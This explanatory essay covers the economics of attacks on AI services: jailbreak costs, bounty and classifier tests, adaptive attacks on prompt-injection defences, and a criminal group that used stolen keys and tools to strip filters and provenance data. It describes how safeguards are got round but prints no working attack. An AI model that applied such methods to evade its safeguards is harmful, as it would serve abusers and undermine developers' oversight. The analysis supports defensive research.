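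Script users have few resources other than patience. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time UK government testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Seven hours of work costs $700 for a professional at $100 an hour, but only $35 for someone whose time is worth $5 an hour. A script user would probably need longer than the testers did, so the actual cost would probably be higher than $35.

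### Who script users are

The best evidence about script users comes from an older trade, booter services, which rent out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A typical subscription costs $10 to $20 a month, and the customer needs no skill or equipment. Professional Security reports that gamers often use these services to get back at other players, and that the largest service carries out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day.

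Customers like these give up little by attacking. They have free evenings but little money, and they want revenge, amusement or something to show their friends. They depend on a service that someone else runs and that can disappear overnight. But they can switch services in minutes, and someone Claude refuses can try Grok just as easily.

Some script users have more at stake. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vakaris Noreika of the security company Nord Security suggests that cybercrime attracts people in places with decent internet access but few legitimate jobs. They lose little by spending time on attacks because their alternatives are poor. Noreika also thinks AI helps novices more than experienced criminals, because novices start from nothing. Nord Security and the employers of some others quoted in the article sell protection against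 such attacks, which gives the people quoted a reason to take the threat seriously.

Conversations between script users are a useful check on such claims. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) draws on CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of posts from underground forums on subjects such as stolen accounts, romance scams and cheating at video games. The researchers search the posts for terms like "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" to study what forum members think of AI tools, whether they adopt them, and where their experiments succeed or fail. The posts are better evidence of interest than of success, because people boast on forums and someone who got what they wanted from a chatbot has little reason to write about it.

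### Whether police action deters them

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), measured how police action affected the number of booter attacks. Their main source was a network of decoy computers that attackers unknowingly used to amplify their traffic, which let the researchers count victims week by week. They modelled the period from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and the long-term rise in attacks, and looked for weeks in which attacks fell well below the expected number. Five such periods matched known events:

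| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and charges three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Courts sentence an author of Mirai, a program used in huge attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| A UK court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
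| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |

Multiplying the fall in attacks by its duration gives a rough total of attacks prevented. Closing the HackForums market prevented about four weeks' worth, the FBI operation about three, and closing Webstresser less than one. The estimate for the Mirai sentence is also about three weeks, but Collier and colleagues are less confident in it because other events were disrupting the market at the time. They found no consistent effect from court cases.

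Because the researchers found the falls before matching them to events, some of the matches could be coincidences. The differences between countries make this less likely. After the Webstresser arrests, for example, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, which rarely hands over suspects. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%. The researchers think this was revenge, and someone weighing only the risk of arrest would not respond that way.

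Later operations had mixed results. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that a wave of closures in December 2022 reduced attacks by 20% to 40% for about six weeks, and that another in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. The two biggest booters survived both waves.

The cheapest measure Collier and colleagues studied may have worked best. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets had risen throughout 2017 but stopped rising during the campaign. Attacks on targets in the US, where the adverts did not appear, rose slightly faster than before. The researchers use the victim's country as a proxy for the attacker's because most victims are other gamers. Attacks on UK targets began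 to rise again a few months after the adverts stopped.

One possible explanation is that people who believed renting an attack was legal put the expected penalty (F) at zero, and the adverts corrected them. Collier and colleagues doubt this. They think the booter community depends on a shared story that the attacks are harmless and practically legal, and that the adverts undermined this story for people who hadn't yet joined. The weak effect of court cases supports their view, because a prison sentence should change the expected penalty more than an advert does. But the adverts also reached people when they were looking for a booter, and many of those people would never have read about a court case, so the data can't separate these explanations.

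### Which defences pay

Blocking known jailbreaks is worth the money even though it doesn't stop skilled attackers. Suppose a bored teenager values a forbidden answer at $20, and copying a published jailbreak takes an hour worth $5. If the jailbreak works half the time, the expected gain is $10, which is more than the hour is worth, so the teenager tries it. Once the developer blocks the published versions, the teenager would have to search for a new one, and even the $58 cost for Grok is nearly three times what the answer is worth to them. Someone who values the answer at $3,000, perhaps because they intend to use it, would still search.

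To stop that person, the developer needs to make the search fail or cost much more. FAR.AI recommends layering filters on requests and answers, monitors of the model's reasoning, and monitors of its internal signals. It attributes Anthropic's and OpenAI's strong results to more than a year of work on such layers. Davies found that more capable models are only slightly harder to jailbreak, which also suggests that developers have to build this protection deliberately.

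Small costs and identity checks should work well against people with almost no money. Collier and colleagues cite a study which found that, after PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the rest may have gone to other services, but a minor inconvenience was apparently enough to drive most of them away.

A chatbot developer can impose such costs while an attacker searches for a jailbreak. At FAR.AI's random success rates, even a smart attacker needs at least 220 harmful requests to find and confirm a universal jailbreak for Grok, and at least 540 for Gemini. If the developer closed each account after 20 harmful requests, and a new account cost $10 in phone numbers and payment cards, the attacker would pay another $110 for Grok or $270 for Gemini. Criminals who resell access could undercut those prices,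 and the phone and payment checks would inconvenience honest users.

Warnings cost even less. Like the British adverts, a refusal reaches people just after they have asked for something they shouldn't have. It could include a warning that the request may be a crime and that the company keeps records. The adverts are encouraging evidence for this, but they concerned a single, clearly illegal service. Many people who jailbreak a chatbot break no law, and a false threat would soon lose its effect.

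Since script users switch so easily, only the lowest price on the market matters. A user with $200 to spend on the search would be unaffected if Google raised the cost of jailbreaking Gemini from $278 to $14,000, because jailbreaking Grok would still cost $58. But if SpaceXAI raised Grok's cost to $278, the user could no longer afford to jailbreak any of the four chatbots. The developer with the weakest safeguards can therefore do the most good by strengthening them, but it also has the least reason to do so if its competitors are already taking the blame for refusing customers.

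FAR.AI has proposed an industry-wide Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the fixed kind should reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Developers can meet the standard with defences their competitors already use and have publicly described. It is voluntary, though FAR.AI suggests governments could require it of any model they buy.

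Such a standard would have less effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. According to Davies, they are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed models. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write most of its harmful test requests. Running a large model takes expensive computers that script users rarely own, but they can rent access by the token from hosting companies. A minimum standard would have to cover those companies too, or the cheapest jailbreaks would then be on their services.

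## Researchers: bounties, prizes and published attacks

The jailbreaks that script users copy often come from researchers. Researchers have deep expertise and their time is expensive, but they usually spend little cash, so in the condition for attacking, their w is high and their C is low. They also value success for different reasons. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has no use for the explanation, but wants a publication, a reputation, or a bounty, which is a reward that a company pays for reporting a flaw. All three require telling somebody, so researchers usually disclose what they find instead of exploiting it.

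Many bounty researchers take part only occasionally. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of participant in Google's bounty programme. Professionals treat bounties as a major source of income. Incidental researchers, who are the majority, look for flaws as a hobby or report one they came across while using a product. Larger rewards barely change what incidental researchers do.

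### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has repeatedly paid researchers to attack classifiers, which gives some idea of what a successful attack costs. These classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers against a written list of rules and block the ones that break them. The rules mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants sent in 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. However, the classifiers also refused about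 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

Anthropic then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that nobody passed all eight in the first five days. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first full pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak. Four participants passed on the sixth and seventh days. One had a universal jailbreak and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid all four, including the two who hadn't qualified for the announced prizes.

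| | Invited test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Full passes | 0 | 4 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Paid per hour of effort | $20 | $15 |
| Paid per full pass | no full passes | $13,750 |
| Hours per full pass | no full passes | 925 |

Sharma and colleagues give a rough range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours for the invited test, so the pay could have been from $13 to $29 an hour. The figure of 339 participants in the public test may be too low, because the same number passed the first question, which suggests that Anthropic left out people who tried and failed.

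At $100 an hour, the labour in the two tests would have cost $472,000 and $370,000. Anthropic paid 20% of the first amount and 15% of the second, and only four entries in the second test won anything. Many participants must have had reasons other than the money, or badly overestimated their chances.

### What the prices reveal about a hostile attacker's cost

The $13,750 is the average prize for a full pass, and a hostile attacker's costs could be much higher or lower. It happens to be close to the $14,200 that the *AI Security Leaderboard* gives as the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but that figure counts the price of automated requests to a later model.

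Hours are more informative, although the average depends on who takes part. The 925 hours per full pass include the time of everyone who failed, many of whom may have been much less skilled than the winners. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a later test in which testers spent about 1,736 hours on the version guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found one serious jailbreak, meaning one that answered more than five of eight questions. The person who found it reported 30 hours of work. At $100 an hour, the jailbreak cost $3,000 if only that person's time is counted, or $173,600 if everyone's is. Nobody could have known the lower figure in advance. The higher one is roughly what someone would expect to pay to hire testers of the same average skill until one succeeded. An attacker who is better than most of the testers should expect a cost somewhere between the two.

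Anthropic notes that its public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out if they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses.

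Other conditions made the tests weaker than a determined attack. Participants in the invited test could collect their reward once an answer had half the usual detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. The size of the prizes also limited how much effort made sense for anyone motivated by money. A group that values a working jailbreak at $1 million can justify far more hours than someone hoping to win $15,000.

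The software developer Simon Willison objected that Anthropic should not have made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because one that answered only some of the questions would still be worrying. How much a partial jailbreak matters depends on how much help the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert making a weapon needs reliable help with nearly every step, and their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting full details for each step, they would get them for all of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time. But partial answers may be enough for someone with training.

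A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker who can't recognise the wrong answers should therefore value a jailbreak less.

### Later versions and larger bounties

Anthropic originally offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the classifiers, all tested with eight questions:

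| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Answered all eight questions | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Quick check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

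Testers found the fewest jailbreaks per attempt in the production version, but with so few successes this could be luck. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest version's rate, the chance of one or none would have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed the reward structure and some of the questions between rounds.

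The efficiency gains are clearer. The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, and its classifiers needed 3.5% as much computing power as those of the oldest version in the table. This made it practical for Anthropic to run it on all of its traffic.

According to a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked for all eight questions on the third version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty round without a winner is therefore much weaker evidence about people who didn't enter than about those who did.

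Anthropic now has a standing programme for reporting universal jailbreaks, including ones that are already public. It also has a bounty programme for ordinary security flaws. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened this bounty programme, which had been private, to everyone in May 2026.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

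Researchers also test each other's defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, instructions hidden in an email or web page that trick an AI system into working for someone other than its user. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, often using a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power.

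| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of earlier or fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | as low as 1% | 95% to 99% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters, guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0% to 28% | 71% to 94% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | near zero | 95% for MELON, over 80% for Data Sentinel |

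The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task, so it isn't quite comparable with the others. The results also depend on the model behind the defence. Attacks succeeded less often against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini than against the other models, and only 47% of the time when it was combined with one of the defences. But they succeeded only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, so much of the resistance came from the model itself.

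Successful attacks usually needed few tries. For each combination of model and defence, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, excluding searches that failed. If each try cost $1, a typical success would have cost no more than $110. The main expense is the expertise needed to build the search. Full knowledge of how the MELON defence worked raised the success rate against it from 76% to 95%.

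Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The main prizes totalled $14,600, with another $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Humans and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that tests with only humans or only software will probably miss attacks that the other would find.

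An older example shows how cheaply experts can learn what a company meant to keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in requests. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The layer is only a small part of each model and isn't enough to run a copy. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

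### Whether real attackers use such methods

Some security researchers doubt that we can learn much about real attackers from experiments like these. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that academics concentrate on sophisticated attacks while real attackers use much simpler ones. Gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal numbers, show how to change an input to get a chosen output. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that Apruzzese's team examined 100 phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords, that had apparently got past an AI filter. The criminals had succeeded with simple changes that required knowledge of phishing but no advanced mathematics.

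Bullwinkel and colleagues work on Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 of the company's own products for weaknesses by October 2024. The team found that basic attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial services don't give. The team also observed that handmade jailbreaks circulate much more widely on forums than gradient-based ones. It recommends testing simple attacks first, and testing the whole product instead of just the model.

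The main reply is that a method only has to be difficult for its first user. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, point out that even bloggers maintain lists of jailbreaks that work on current models. They also describe a one-line instruction that, for 22 months, could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's models. FAR.AI's toolkit came mostly from public sources.

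The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and prefer methods that work on ordinary text, which are closer to what Microsoft's team recommends. They also accept that filters can be useful for stopping some unsophisticated attackers. They and Microsoft's team still disagree about how soon a new method becomes a tool that anyone can use. A jailbreak that someone can paste into a chat window may spread within hours of publication, while an attack that needs the model's weights and many processors may never reach script users. Companies should therefore prepare for published text attacks immediately, but can give attacks that need the weights lower priority unless they expect a well-equipped attacker or release their weights.

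### Paying researchers and using what they find

Larger bounties can produce better reports. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared reports from the 18 months before the change with those from the six months after it. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 a month to 4.67, and the average payment for them rose from $5,064 to $13,017. Google spent about $53,000 more a month on these reports and received about three more of them, so each additional report cost roughly $16,800. This is more than the average payment because Google also paid more for reports it would have received anyway.

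Higher pay had less effect on the broader group of flaws that Google rated high or critical in severity. Payments for these more than tripled, but the number of reports rose by only 55%. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, though a few were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, warn that other events could have contributed to the changes. They also note that in 2025, AI tools led to large numbers of worthless reports across the industry, so a company that raises its bounties should budget for people to read the reports.

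A bounty can attract a researcher even if a criminal would pay more. Suppose a buyer offers a researcher $50,000 for a jailbreak, and selling it carries a 20% chance of losing $150,000 in fines and future income. The sale is then worth $20,000 on average, so a $25,000 bounty is worth more, even before counting the reputation it brings. Someone who is hard to prosecute or has no career to lose would still sell.

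Legal protection for testers costs a company even less. The researcher in the first section's example expected to come out $700 ahead. If that researcher faced a 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill, the expected legal cost would be $1,000, so the test would not be worth doing. A company can remove most of that risk by promising in writing not to sue people who follow its testing rules. The promise gives little protection to criminals, who break those rules anyway.

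Reports are only useful if the company acts on them quickly. If 100 people a day use a published jailbreak, it will be used 300 times if the company closes it after three days, and about 67,000 times if the company takes 22 months. But Williams-King and colleagues warn that developers often block one version of an attack and leave similar ones open, and a researcher may need only an afternoon to find one. To stop the researcher, the company has to fix the underlying weakness, which takes longer, so it makes sense to block the known version first.

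The company should then ask testers to attack the repaired system, tell them how it works and give them time to adjust. Nasr and colleagues recommend this for human testers, and Anthropic described its design to the participants in its invited test. A bounty works well for reaching many people with different ideas, but the experts who broke Anthropic's third version were not taking part in one. Companies that need to know whether such experts can break their systems will probably have to hire them directly.

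## Criminal organisations: stealing and reselling access to AI services

Criminal organisations can make money from AI systems by stealing access to a paid service and selling it. The best-documented group doing this is one that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. It used keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to run DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and sold the access to others, some of whom wanted images that the service blocks. Nearly everything public about the group comes from Microsoft, which sued it, so these details are one side's allegations.

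### How Storm-2139 worked

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images. Each key is a string of 52 random characters that identifies a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected exposed keys from public sources. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run programs that search for them. But Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the same day, says the company doesn't know how the group got all of the keys. It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in data from breaches. Undated slides published by NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, put the number of compromised keys at 379.

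Microsoft divides the group into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote two tools. One, called de3u, gave customers a simple page where they could describe the picture they wanted. The other was a reverse proxy, a server that sat between the customer and Azure, sent each request on with a stolen key and returned the picture. The providers adapted these tools and sold access, often in tiers at different prices. The roles overlapped. Microsoft's diagram lists "Fiz", who lives in Iran, as a provider, but the complaint also links Fiz to the code for de3u.

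Customers therefore needed no technical skill, just as script users need none to rent booters. To help customers get around the safeguards, de3u tried to stop Azure from rewriting their requests and reported when a filter had refused one. The proxy could also remove the hidden data that marked a picture as AI-generated.

The complaint covers seven users. Four allegedly made images such as sexual pictures of celebrities without their consent, but the other three don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Presumably those three wanted to use the service without paying Microsoft's prices, so better safeguards would not have deterred them.

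Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, which it says ended the group's use of them in September 2024. It then sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court, in a case that Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates to 19 December. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025.

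The members reacted within days. On channels that Microsoft was watching, they speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed other members. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and suggested that its operators might have stolen millions of dollars from Azure.

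In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names in case prosecutors wanted to charge them. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's cases up to June 2026, records the seizure but no arrest or judgment. It does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for members of two groups that sold phishing kits.

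### The accounts of a reseller

The public figures are weak evidence of what Storm-2139 earned. The complaint values the stolen services at more than $5,000, but that is the minimum for a claim under the US computer fraud law. It also seeks $200 to $2,500 for each of the at least 2,500 times the group bypassed Microsoft's controls, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. Those sums are legal penalties, not measured losses. The figure of 3,500 users comes from an email by someone who was trying to get others into trouble.

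To see how such a business makes money, suppose a group has 500 subscribers who each month pay $20 and use $60 worth of computing. A stolen key costs $25 to find or buy and provides $1,500 of computing before its owner notices, so the group needs 20 keys a month. Its members work 150 hours a month and could earn $40 an hour from their next-best fraud.

| Monthly accounts | With stolen keys | Paying for the computing |
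|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Computing | $0 (victims pay $30,000) | −$30,000 |
| Stolen keys | −$500 | $0 |
| Servers and web addresses | −$500 | −$500 |
| Labour | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Profit | $3,000 | −$26,500 |

The business is profitable only because someone else pays for the computing. Victims lose $30,000 when the group makes $3,000, so estimates of victims' losses greatly overstate how attractive the crime is. Many of these estimates come from companies that sell protection. Microsoft, the victim in this case, also sells security products.

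Free computing doesn't guarantee high profits, because any other thief with a supply of keys has the same advantage and can charge $15. With enough competitors, the price should fall until it barely covers the members' time.

Thieves were still collecting these keys in 2026. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM gateways, which companies use to send requests to several AI providers. A gateway can hold a key for each provider, so a single break-in could give a reseller access to models from all of them. The paper also describes attackers who mined cryptocurrency on the computers they had broken into. Thieves can mine with stolen computing power when they can't sell it, because mining needs no customers.

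Criminals also rent out ordinary commercial software. Microsoft (2026) took legal action in the United States and Britain against RedVDS, a subscription service that rented criminals cheap virtual computers running unlicensed copies of Windows. Its customers used generative AI to choose victims and impersonate people the victims trusted. Microsoft attributes about $70 million in reported US fraud losses since March 2025 to RedVDS customers, including $7.3 million from one pharmaceutical company.

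### What sets a gang's budget

A gang usually funds its attacks with the earnings from earlier ones, and it can buy what it doesn't know how to make. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian market for attack tools, where participants could see the full range of services on offer. One supplier, the Vietnam-based group Storm-1152, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals. Microsoft puts the group's revenue in the millions of dollars, and even $10 million would be just over one cent per account.

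Other suppliers are expensive. Fox Tempest, which Microsoft shut down in May 2026, sold fraudulent signatures that made malware look like legitimate software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Group Operating Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* (2026), the standard service cost $5,000 and put the customer in a queue, priority service cost $7,500, and the fastest service cost $9,500. The hypothetical reseller would need almost two months' profit to buy the standard service, while a successful ransomware gang could pay for it with a single ransom.

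These prices also suggest how much delay costs the customers. Even a gang with plenty of cash must expect to lose at least $4,500 by waiting if it pays that much extra to avoid the queue. Perhaps it has already broken into a company and fears that someone will notice, or has ten people with nothing to do until the program is ready.

The hypothetical reseller makes $9,000 a month, or $60 an hour, before counting its members' time as an expense, so it would leave AI services for a fraud that paid more. Gangs also compare companies with one another, so a company only has to be a slightly less attractive target than the next one to avoid being attacked.

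### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though almost everyone has a weak point somewhere and security engineers often assume that a defence is only as strong as its weakest point. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that this is because criminals attack people in large numbers, and such an attack must make money on average, not just from some victims. In their example, guessing that people protect their bank accounts with their dog's name would open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

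Suppose an attacker pays 50 cents to discover each name, and one account in 1,000 can be broken into and yields $300. Targeting a million people costs $500,000 and brings in $300,000, a loss of $200,000. Targeting only the 1,000 people whose accounts yield money would be profitable, but the attacker can't tell in advance who they are.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that criminals need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of victims or an efficient way to find the right victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* applies this to attackers who have to work on each victim separately. They reach far fewer people, so they must find victims who are worth much more than average. They can do this only if wealth is visible and concentrated in few hands. Stealing keys from published code is easier, because a program can search thousands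 of projects for little more than the cost of searching one, and can recognise a key when it finds it.

The argument depends on the cost of attacks, which automation is changing. If software could discover a dog's name for 5 cents, the million names would cost $50,000 and the attack would make $250,000. lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a similar point from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. An attacker's return is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it. If that work costs $50,000 and each victim yields $10, the attacker needs 5,000 victims to break even. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the attacker needs 100, and software with a few hundred users becomes worth attacking.

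*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams) provides evidence that the cost of developing an exploit used to matter a great deal. The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of real mass attacks, drawn from two million attack signatures, fit these predictions. But in the model, attackers behave this way because developing an exploit has a high initial cost, and this is the cost that AI may reduce most. Companies that delay updates because criminals have been slow in the past are taking a growing risk.

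Some costs don't fall with automation. Suppose the people who move the stolen money out of each bank account keep $280 of the $300. The attacker is left with $20,000 from the thousand accounts, which doesn't even cover the $50,000 for automated research. Florêncio and Herley's condition still holds, but the attacker is now limited by the cost of collecting the money instead of the cost of finding victims.

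In June 2026, Google sued a group accused of running scams. The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026) reports that the group used Google's Gemini model and sent 2.5 million messages in two weeks, with links to 9,000 fake websites. If each message cost a tenth of a cent, the total cost was $2,500, which the group could recover by taking $100 each from 25 people, or one person for every 100,000 messages.

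The FBI linked AI to $893 million of the roughly $21 billion in cybercrime losses it recorded in 2025, or about 4%. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether the person who deceived them used AI. But even if it were several times higher, most losses would still come from frauds that were already profitable without AI.

### Why extortion depends on reputation

A ransomware victim pays before getting its files back, so it will pay only if it expects the gang to restore them. If the gang has stolen data and promises to delete it, the victim can never verify the deletion and can judge the promise only by whether the gang published the data of earlier victims who paid.

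Suppose an established gang attacks 50 companies a year and demands $200,000 from each, and 30% of them pay. It takes in $3 million a year, and each percentage point in the payment rate is worth $100,000. An AI tool could save the gang $300,000 a year in labour, but it sometimes damages files beyond repair. If victims hear about this and the payment rate drops to 25%, the gang loses $500,000 in ransoms and ends up $200,000 worse off than without the tool.

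A new gang that plans to attack five companies and disappear has no reputation for restoring files to protect. It will therefore probably adopt unreliable tools sooner than an established gang, and victims who can't tell gangs apart may then stop paying any of them. This gives established gangs a reason to use a recognisable name and answer victims' questions promptly. Defenders can exploit the gangs' reliance on reputation by publicising cases in which a gang took the money and failed to restore the files.

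Extortion is much harder for a criminal whom victims can't trust to keep a promise. Google sued the operators of a botnet, a network of millions of infected computers. King & Spalding's *Southern District of New York Issues Terminating Sanctions* reports that the court found Google had good reason to believe the operators had made an "extortionate" offer to hand over the private cryptocurrency keys connected with the botnet for $2 million. Google could not have known whether they had kept copies of the keys.

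### Where criminals misjudge their interests

The botnet's operators also overestimated their chances in court. They tried to use discovery, the American procedure that makes each side disclose evidence, and the judge ruled that this was a wilful attempt to defraud the court. They lost by default and had to pay Google's legal costs, so they would probably have spent less by staying out of the case.

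Members of Storm-2139 made simpler mistakes. An anonymous post pointed out that Fiz had leaked a real first name on two code-sharing sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Publishing the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers earned the group nothing and gave the company and the police another reason to pursue it.

Accusing one another is harder to call irrational. A member who expects Microsoft to identify everyone eventually may benefit from sending an email that blames someone else, even though the group would do better if nobody talked. Weak secrecy can also result from the need to attract customers. Strangers have to be able to find a seller easily, and investigators can pose as customers, as Microsoft's did with Fox Tempest. A reseller who accepted only trusted friends would be safer but would have few subscribers.

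Court cases make criminals look more careless than they are, because the careless ones are easier to identify. A defence that relies on attackers using their real names will miss the careful ones.

### Which defences pay, and when they only move the crime

Limits on each key are a cheap way to damage a reseller. If a spending cap reduced what the invented group could get from a key from $1,500 to $200, it would need 150 keys a month instead of 20. Those keys would cost $3,750, turning the group's monthly profit of $3,000 into a loss of $250. Keys that expire after a few hours have a similar effect, and Microsoft already advises customers to replace keys regularly or use its log-in system instead. But a cap can cut off a legitimate customer on a busy day, so some companies may prefer an alert at $200 and a higher cap.

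The provider can also make the stolen service worth less to its buyers. Its investigators could subscribe, send requests they can recognise and cancel the stolen keys used to process them. If the interruptions forced the group to cut its price from $20 to $12, its monthly revenue would fall to $6,000 and it would lose $1,000 a month. The interruptions would put off buyers who want cheap access more than those who want forbidden pictures, because the latter have fewer alternatives.

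Seizures impose a larger cost all at once. Losing its website might cost the reseller $5,000 in two weeks of lost sales and another $4,000 for 100 hours of repair work, which together equal three months' profit. Microsoft says its action against Storm-1152 reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, though this is the company's own measure. Seizing a supplier such as Storm-1152 or RedVDS can also disrupt many gangs at once.

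The threat of prison is a weaker deterrent. In the Egyptian case, the court imposed sentences of two to three years and fines of about $30,000. Two years of lost work at $40 an hour comes to about $160,000, so the total penalty is roughly $190,000. The reseller makes $36,000 a year in profit, so the expected penalty exceeds the profit only if the yearly risk of conviction is above 19%. Criminals whose governments shield them face a far lower risk. A lawsuit against them is still useful because it lets the company legally seize websites and can produce evidence about who else is involved.

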